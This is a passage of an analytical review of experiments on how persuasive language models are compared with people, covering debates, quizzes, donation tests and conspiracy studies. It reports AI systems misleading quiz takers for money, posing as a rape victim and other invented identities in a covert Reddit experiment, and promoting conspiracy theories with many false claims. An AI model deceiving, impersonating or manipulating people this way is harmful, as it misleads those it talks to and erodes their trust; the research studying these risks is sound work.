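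### In what sense the skill is native

Neither experiment measured how persuasive a model is immediately after pretraining. Models at that stage are hard to test because, when given the instruction "write a persuasive message", they may continue with a list of similar instructions. Researchers could instead give the model the opening of a canvasser's conversation to continue, but Hackenburg and colleagues wanted models that would reliably do the task, so they gave every open model some basic training first.

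That took little training. In a pilot, they trained a raw 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 examples of general instructions with good answers, and compared it with the chatbot Meta had made from the same model using its own extensive methods. They found no significant difference in how persuasive the two were. Which of three public collections the examples came from made no significant difference either. Ten thousand assorted questions and answers are unlikely to teach much rhetoric, so the model had probably learned most of its persuasive skill in pretraining, and the examples taught it to follow instructions.

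I would not lean on the pilot too heavily, since it had only 2,325 participants and used single messages.

In the later conversations, the developer's version of Qwen1.5-72B clearly outperformed the one with generic training. Chatbots had written many of the answers in the training examples, so the researchers had to filter out phrases like "As an AI language model". A raw model trained on such answers may pick up some of a finished chatbot's persuasive manner as it learns to follow instructions.

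Other comparisons suggest the same thing but are inconclusive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote more persuasive political messages for particular kinds of people than its predecessor GPT-3 did. ChatGPT had more conversational training, but it also came from a more advanced model, so either could explain the difference. The survey also describes a test in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request. Small models may therefore seem unpersuasive partly because they have poor control over a skill they already have to some degree.

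The skill is native in the sense that general-purpose models have it without anyone training them to persuade. Pretraining supplies most of the material, and a little general instruction makes it usable. Later training can still add two or three points to the same underlying model, about as much as a very large increase in compute. The developer may not be aiming at persuasion, since training on what users approve of could also have this effect. When a model becomes a strong persuader therefore depends partly on what its developer rewards, which Hinton's account leaves out.

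The idea that models persuade by modelling the reader has weaker support. If they had learned from text which arguments suit which people, information about the person they were talking to should make them much more persuasive. In the Levers study, this information added less than half a point on average. The models may have learned mainly what convinces people in general, or the conversation may have revealed enough to make the extra details redundant.

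Neither experiment varied the models' training text. A direct test would train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, one on ordinary writing and the other on writing with the arguments, sales copy and quarrels removed, then give both the same instruction training and measure how well each persuades people. If the second model persuaded just as well, persuasive ability would look like a by-product of writing clearly and knowing a lot of facts, and would owe little to examples of persuasion in the training text.

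## Messages, debates and forum posts compared with ordinary people

The scaling experiments compare models with one another, so a model could improve on that measure and still be less persuasive than an ordinary person. To compare models with people, researchers had to give some participants a human persuader. Between 2022 and 2025, they mostly recruited persuaders who were easy to find, such as survey participants earning a few dollars. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have since replaced them several times. The results are dated, but they show roughly when models became as persuasive as ordinary people.

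### Policy messages by GPT-3

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run in November and December 2022, as ChatGPT came out. An earlier version circulated in 2023 as *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*. The 4,829 participants, all in the United States, rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one message, and rated the policy again. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and others read one by a fellow participant. The control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The human writers got the same instruction as the model, to write about 200 words in favour of the policy, and the most persuasive of them would win $100.

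On banning smoking in public places, GPT-3's messages raised support by 3.62 points more than the control text did (95% interval 1.92 to 5.32), and the human messages raised it by 3.36. On banning assault weapons, GPT-3.5's messages raised support by 1.81 points and the human messages by 2.35. A further experiment, without human writers, covered four more policies, including a carbon tax. The model's effect in that experiment was 3.15 points.

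These figures are consistent with a tie, but they are imprecise. On the smoking ban, the interval for the gap between GPT-3 and the human writers runs from −1.60 to 2.12 points, so either side could have been ahead by half the size of the whole effect. The weapons experiment was larger, and its interval runs from −1.74 to 0.70 points.

The human writers were also a modest benchmark. For the smoking ban, Bai and colleagues accepted only writers who already leaned towards it, which probably helped, but they didn't require any writer to have experience of persuading people. Fifty messages competed for the $100, so the average writer could expect to win about $2. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that political consultants might well have beaten the models.

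GPT-3 was clumsy by later standards, but it seems to have matched lay writers at persuasion before most people had used a chatbot. About 94% of its readers in the weapons experiment assumed a human had written the message. Readers rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who told more stories. The two kinds of message may therefore have persuaded people in somewhat different ways, although the evidence for this is only correlational.

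In another condition, a participant picked the most promising of five AI messages and someone else read it. The chosen messages had an effect of 5.04 points on the smoking ban and 2.35 on the weapons ban. Pooled over both experiments, choosing added 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. A trained reward model, choosing from more candidates and in live conversation, later added more than two points with a similar procedure, so ordinary people may not be very good at telling which message will work.

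### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In a debate, unlike in a single message, a persuader can respond to the other person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) put 900 Americans into timed text debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a proposition such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer then assigned them a side at random and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, then rated the proposition again.

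Half of the opponents also received six facts about the person they were debating, namely gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" in choosing its arguments. There were 150 debates with each of the four kinds of opponent, and the researchers compared everyone with the people who had debated an uninformed human:

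| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The figure of 81.2% became the headline, usually in a converted form. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives:

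new odds = 1 × 1.812 = 1.812

new chance = 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

Suppose two people start with the same rating, and one debates the informed GPT-4 while the other debates a human. If they end with different ratings, there is a 64.4% chance that the one who debated GPT-4 moved further towards the opponent's side. Converting the interval in the same way gives a range of about 56% to 72%.

The comparison excludes pairs who end with the same rating, and there may be many of them on a five-point scale. If half of all pairs tied (an invented figure), GPT-4 would come out ahead in 32% of pairs and the human in 18%, which sounds much less impressive. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a later paper, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, without mentioning that ties were excluded.

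GPT-4 did not convert 64% of its opponents, and the 81% is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. Suppose that after debating a human, 30% of people with a given starting view end up at 4 or above on the opponent's side. Their odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which is a chance of about 44%. In this example, an 81% increase in odds means 14 more people in every hundred.

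In a simpler analysis, which the researchers consider less suitable for ratings of this kind, the informed GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than a human did on the five-point scale. Part of that gap arose because people who debated any other kind of opponent tended to finish more convinced of the side they had argued, even though a computer had assigned it to them. Writing arguments for a position can strengthen a person's belief in it, so an opponent had to overcome that effect before it could shift anyone toward the other side.

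The experiment found no clear advantage over people for GPT-4 without the personal data, but the interval is so wide that GPT-4 could have been somewhat worse or a great deal better. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, corrected a calculation error, changed the value to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that the experiment had shown an advantage from personalization over plain GPT-4. GPT-4 with personal data did beat humans without it, but the data don't show how much of that was due to the six facts. Similarly, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not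 clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The human debaters were at some disadvantage because they earned a flat fee, had only minutes to absorb a stranger's profile, and often argued for a side they didn't believe in. Arguing for the wrong side seems not to have mattered much. When the researchers kept only the opponents who agreed with their assigned side, the informed GPT-4's advantage was if anything larger, at 122.8%, though the interval was very wide (6.2% to 367.3%). GPT-4 had a handicap too, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. The humans wrote more, so the model's advantage in this experiment didn't come from the length of its arguments.

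About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 guessed that they were facing an AI. People who believed this, rightly or wrongly, moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have inferred from a good argument that a machine had written it. After adjusting for what people believed, most of the informed GPT-4's advantage remained, at 70.2%.

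### A quiz with money at stake

Neither the debaters nor the people they debated had much reason to care about the outcome. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave both sides an incentive. An earlier version, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author, had a bolder title, in which language models simply "are" more persuasive than people with incentives.

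In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Each question offered two answers and concerned trivia, an illusion or a forecast. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, a computer assigned the partner to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

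Quiz takers chose the answer their partner was pushing 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Those figures include all the answers that people would have given anyway, so it is more informative to look at how many questions they got right:

| Partner's aim | No partner | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
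| Steer towards the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

The human persuaders raised people's accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the truth and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for a falsehood. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, almost twice the drop the humans caused. People still resisted the false answers more often than not, following Claude 45.7% of the time and a human 35.4% of the time.

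This is stronger evidence than a shift on an opinion scale in one respect, because people lost money when they believed the wrong thing. But changing someone's vote should be harder than changing their answer to a trivia question. People's identities don't depend on trivia answers, and an anonymous partner who sounds sure of the answer may well know it.

Claude's advantage also shrank over a quiz. On the first question it was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its success then fell by about one point per question, while theirs did not fall. At that rate, its advantage would be around four points by the tenth question. Claude's success fell mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers, with no significant decline when it was arguing for right ones.

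Liu and colleagues counted a quiz taker as having seen through an attempt to mislead them if they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while their partner argued for the wrong one. After seeing through Claude, people followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The corresponding figures for human partners barely differed. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude after catching it misleading them, but seeing through an attempt was not randomly assigned, so naturally sceptical people may account for some of the gap. If the pattern is real, a system that repeatedly misleads the same person might lose credibility, and experiments with one short conversation will overstate how well it can persuade over months.

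A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a smaller advantage. People chose the answer it argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for the earlier human persuaders on the same types of question, and the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans only at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders, so the two rates come from separate groups of participants.

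Although the human persuaders were paid, they typed only about 14 words per question, while Claude produced about 70. A typical human persuader may have done little more than name an answer and sound confident. Liu and colleagues found some signs that words like "completely" and "definitely" helped Claude, but this was an exploratory analysis of word counts.

### Experienced debaters

One objection to these findings is that the human opponents were unskilled. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which two sides argue for and against a motion and an audience picks the winner. Five raters then read each debate without knowing who had written what, picked a winner, and scored both sides on eleven qualities.

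Llama won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Five raters for each of 100 debates should give 500 verdicts, and 51.2% of 500 is exactly 256. If the verdicts were all independent, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points either way. The real margin is wider, since raters of the same debate presumably tend to agree. The result is about what one would expect from a model as good as the average experienced debater.

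The model scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most matters of substance, including evidence and how convincing the arguments were. This is a weaker result than one would expect from the comparisons with ordinary people, but far better than that of IBM's Project Debater against a champion in 2019.

The raters judged who had won a debate between two other parties, which is different from being persuaded themselves. But the researchers also recorded the raters' own positions before and after the debate. These tended to shift towards the side the rater had named as the winner, whether that was the model's or the human's. The verdicts therefore had some connection with persuasion, though the direction of influence isn't clear, because a rater who comes to agree with one side will probably also think it argued better.

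### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike these participants, the users of r/changemyview did not know they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, people invite counterarguments to their opinions and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted well over a thousand AI-written comments there over about four months, from accounts that passed for ordinary users.

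The replies came from commercial and open language models in three versions. One used only the post. Another had extra training on past comments that had earned deltas. The personalized version also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from their Reddit history.

The models also invented personal histories. According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

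In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that about 18% of the personalized replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of replies based on the post alone and 9% of replies from the version with extra training. They put the rate for ordinary human replies at about 3%, so their AI replies succeeded three to six times as often.

The moderators objected that people come to the forum to discuss their views with other people, and that the researchers had experimented on them without permission. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee. Inferring strangers' personal characteristics to influence them is troubling in itself, and some of the discussions concerned rape and abuse.

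The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that the risks to users were small, and that the public needed to know what malicious actors could already do with the same tools. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and after the public reaction the researchers decided not to publish.

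The results would be weak evidence even if everyone had consented. No journal reviewed them. The researchers compared their AI replies with what people on the forum usually write, rather than randomly assigning posters to get an AI or a human reply. Many of those human comments are quick remarks that nobody expected to change anyone's mind. A fair comparison would need people who were trying as hard as the models, answering the same posts at the same time.

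The invented identities also make the draft's figures harder to interpret. A reader who believes a reply that says "I was a victim of this myself" has what looks like new evidence, and may reasonably change their mind because of it. An honest human without that experience cannot offer the same evidence. The figures therefore combine the models' skill at arguing with the advantage of lying about who they are, and the design does not separate the two. Unlike the results of most experiments, the deltas do at least reflect the reaction of a person who had really held the opinion.

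### What OpenAI's percentiles measure

OpenAI had already tested its models on the same forum's discussions, without posting anything there. Its staff collected old posts and the human replies to them, then had models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored at the 38th percentile of human replies, while GPT-4o and o1, the company's leading models at the end of 2024, scored between the 80th and 90th.

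A model at the 85th percentile would get the higher rating in 85% of comparisons between a random reply of its own and a random human reply. The percentile doesn't measure how much better the model's replies are, since a narrow win counts the same as a large one. A reply could also rate highly without changing anyone's mind, because the evaluators were third parties rating replies to somebody else's post.

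The percentile also sounds more impressive than it is, because the comparison is with typical forum comments. If about 3% of human replies earn a delta, as the Zurich researchers' baseline suggests, and the evaluators' ratings ranked the replies perfectly, then every reply that changed somebody's mind would be above the 97th percentile, and a reply at the 85th would have failed. The models' pretraining data may also contain some of the old threads, including the replies that worked.

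Still, the rise from the 38th percentile to the 80s within about two years is hard to explain by the choice of baseline, because the baseline was the same for every model. The rise is evidence that models got better at writing replies that people consider persuasive. Bai and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues could not show this, because neither group tested successive models under the same conditions.

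### An average over old and new models

By late 2025 there were enough experiments to combine. For *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for studies that directly compared AI and human persuaders and reported enough statistics to use. They found seven, with 17,422 participants in total. These studies supplied twelve separate results, five of which came from the experiments by Bai, Salvi, Liu and their colleagues.

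Different studies use different scales, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit called Hedges' g:

g = (average for the AI − average for the human) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A g of 0.5 means the AI's average score is half a standard deviation above the humans'. The correction makes almost no difference in studies of this size.

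Across the twelve results, AI and human persuaders were about equally good on average (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a divisive issue, this is a difference of half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

The results behind the average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce, so the true effects probably differ between studies. That is unsurprising, because the studies used different measures and different human comparisons. One experiment counted quiz answers, and another asked people to rate how effective a message about vaccination was. The human persuaders ranged from lay writers hoping to win $100 to a public health authority.

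The models also varied, which can make an average misleading. Suppose four successive generations of models were each tested once against the same kind of person, with g values of −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The oldest model would be less persuasive than people, the newest would be more persuasive, and a reasonable guess for the next one would be 0.25. Someone who saw only the average, which is zero, would conclude that AI is as persuasive as people.

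The real data might contain such a trend. The earliest studies tended to favour the human persuaders, and as Hölbling and colleagues added later studies in date order, the average human advantage shrank to roughly zero. But when they grouped the results by model, they found no significant differences between the GPT-3 family, the GPT-4 family and Claude.

When the researchers adjusted for the topic and for whether people read a single message or had a conversation, the GPT-3 family appeared significantly *more* persuasive than the GPT-4 family. This finding is unreliable because the analysis estimated six quantities from twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

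In the studies listed, all five results for the GPT-3 family came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only the GPT-4 family appears in both formats, but its single messages were health stories and its conversations were political debates. If Claude does better than GPT-3 in such data, no adjustment can show whether the newer model is more persuasive or whether conversation gives an AI more opportunity to persuade. The controlled comparisons of models in the last section are better evidence, and they suggest that both are true.

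The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the average is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Contests between AI and professional persuaders followed about a year later. That comparison had been missing since Bai and colleagues first mentioned political consultants.

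## Conversations against experts, and what gives the model its edge

Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants, including the control groups. The June 2026 version of their paper was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The later version limits the claim to text-based dialogue and adds a follow-up survey from September.

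Three of the experiments measured opinions on UK policy, and the fourth measured charitable giving. In the opinion experiments, the AI persuaders were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

### The human opponents

The researchers started with 132 ordinary survey workers, who earned £12 an hour and could win a £10 bonus. To find better persuaders, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and took 87 of the top performers. This group could earn up to £1,000 in prizes, plus about £8 per conversation depending on how close they came to the AI's effect.

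The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect in points | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
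|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

These leads are based on the AI's average across all three opinion experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment.

The tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than random laypeople, so selection and incentives evidently matter. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, but canvassing experience may not transfer well to typing arguments about policy. Salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

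The researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments, because a few people could match the AI even if the average person didn't. The highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. The method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. But without that adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

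A warmer style didn't help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. The AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor, who starts with trust that no debater in the experiment had. The participants were also paid volunteers, who often took part several times.

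### A pound to give away

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get people to give up money, which moving a slider on a survey doesn't require. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after their conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments.

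People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable, at 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

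It is unclear which of Claude's tactics worked. It was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research on getting people to act. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics the survey asked about, with the largest gap in helping them plan how to act. But someone who has just decided to give may rate their partner highly on everything.

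The experiment shows that the advantage can extend to behavior, though it cost participants little, since nobody had to give more than a pound and the researchers had supplied the money.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The debaters may have lost because they hadn't yet learned the AI's methods, or because they couldn't write as fast as it did. The second experiment tested both possibilities.

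For the first, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims.

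The coached debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance. The interval also includes useful improvements, so coaching may still help. But the coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

For the second possibility, the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length. Delaying its replies was easy, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

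new target = (desired average − share of conversations completed × average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

The desired average was 51 words. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words. The models averaged 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

At that pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

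A computer assigned people at random to the fast or the slow AI, so the restriction must have caused the drop. This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage over experts comes from its throughput. Even when restricted to human speed, the AI matched champion debaters who had prepared for about 16 hours.

The experiment provides less support for the more specific idea that the AI persuades people through the number of claims it makes. The restriction reduced the number of claims, but it also reduced the number of words, made people wait, and gave them more time to think of objections. People also rated the slower AI as more human. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. This suggests that information mattered, but the other changes may also have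 played a part.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Each group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. This correlation can't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because the groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, and receptive listeners may draw out more claims by asking more questions. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary their number at random while keeping length and speed the same.

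One comparison in the study doesn't fit the theory very well. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation was a 54% increase, coaching took the debaters from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12, yet it did no better. Suppose that persuasive effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers assume. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, so going from 4.6 to 12 should bring:

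4.2 × ln(12 ÷ 4.6) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The actual difference was zero, and the interval excludes anything above 1.6. Either the debaters were more persuasive with each claim, or something else about the fast AI explains part of its advantage.

The rules of the experiment also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in prepared answers, so the gap in speed may be smaller outside the experiment.

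### Information, personal details and accuracy

The Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of information in another way. It randomly assigned models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible, while others asked for storytelling, moral reframing (appeals to the listener's moral values), or facts and evidence. Models prompted to use facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. Models were less persuasive than with the basic prompt when asked to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's experiences.

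The result doesn't prove that facts persuade better than empathy, because current models may just be bad at deep canvassing. But since the prompts were randomly assigned, it is stronger evidence that information persuades than the correlation between groups of persuaders. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the restricted AI's 25 fewer claims in the expert study should have reduced its effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. Extra claims probably add less when a conversation already contains many.

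Information about the listener made models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried giving models the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, training models on data that included nine facts such as age and party, and using those details to select replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. This fits with the correction by Salvi and colleagues, who withdrew their claim that personal data gave an advantage.

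The methods that did make models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals', judged 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The update that had made GPT-4o so much more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

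Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive options. The effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and the conversations would contain many more false claims:

average condition: 5.6 claims × 16% inaccurate ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation

most persuasive conditions: 22.5 claims × 30% inaccurate ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation

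This doesn't necessarily mean that lying helps. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive. A model that has to make twenty claims about a narrow topic may run out of true ones. The researchers also told one model to make things up, which didn't make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

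### When asking for evidence backfires

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants and covered lower college fees for illegal immigrants and a $15 minimum wage.

The models did beat campaign advertising. On college fees, talking to an AI raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for watching a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the AI shifted 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advert. A technical fault blanked out the minimum-wage video, so the 5.9% estimate comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. These figures count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared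 with points on a 0–100 scale.

The comparison with adverts is useful for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it isn't a fair test of skill, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds while a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the AI.

The effect of the information prompt depended on the model:

| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
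|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small, especially in August. The losses for the two GPT models are harder to dismiss, and GPT-5 lost nearly half its effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had benefited from the same prompt in the Levers study, so this can't be a general weakness of OpenAI's models. The newer models may already use plenty of facts when told simply to persuade. If so, the prompt would mainly displace other things that work.

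Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative, was associated with the largest changes of opinion. GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference, and arguing directly against the person was associated with smaller changes.

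Cause and effect may be reversed in these associations. A model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, and more likely to argue with someone who is resisting. The evidence rating also captures how prominent sources and numbers were, which is different from how many claims the model made.

So the information prompt does not suit every model, and Hackenburg and colleagues' expert study may have understated how persuasive some models can be. Every AI in the study's opinion experiments, including GPT-5.4, had instructions to rely on information. If GPT-5.4 reacts as GPT-5 did, simpler instructions could have made it more persuasive.

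### Elections and conspiracy theories

Opinions about candidates and conspiracies might be harder to move than opinions about policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran another experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do, although the advert figures came from other experiments.

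Facts and arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. Lin and colleagues also forbade some models to use facts and evidence, to see how much persuasion depended on them. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may damage a model's performance in general, so a weaker effect wouldn't show that facts had made the model persuasive.

In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

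In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered with evidence tailored to their version of the theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. A later test, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, found that such conversations work whether or not people recognise their partner as an AI. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people seeing a machine as neutral and nonjudgmental.

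The same method also works for persuading people of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some then talked to a model that argued for the theory, and others to a model that argued against it. The experiments had no control group because control groups in earlier experiments of this kind had shown almost no change.

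| Model | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

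GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

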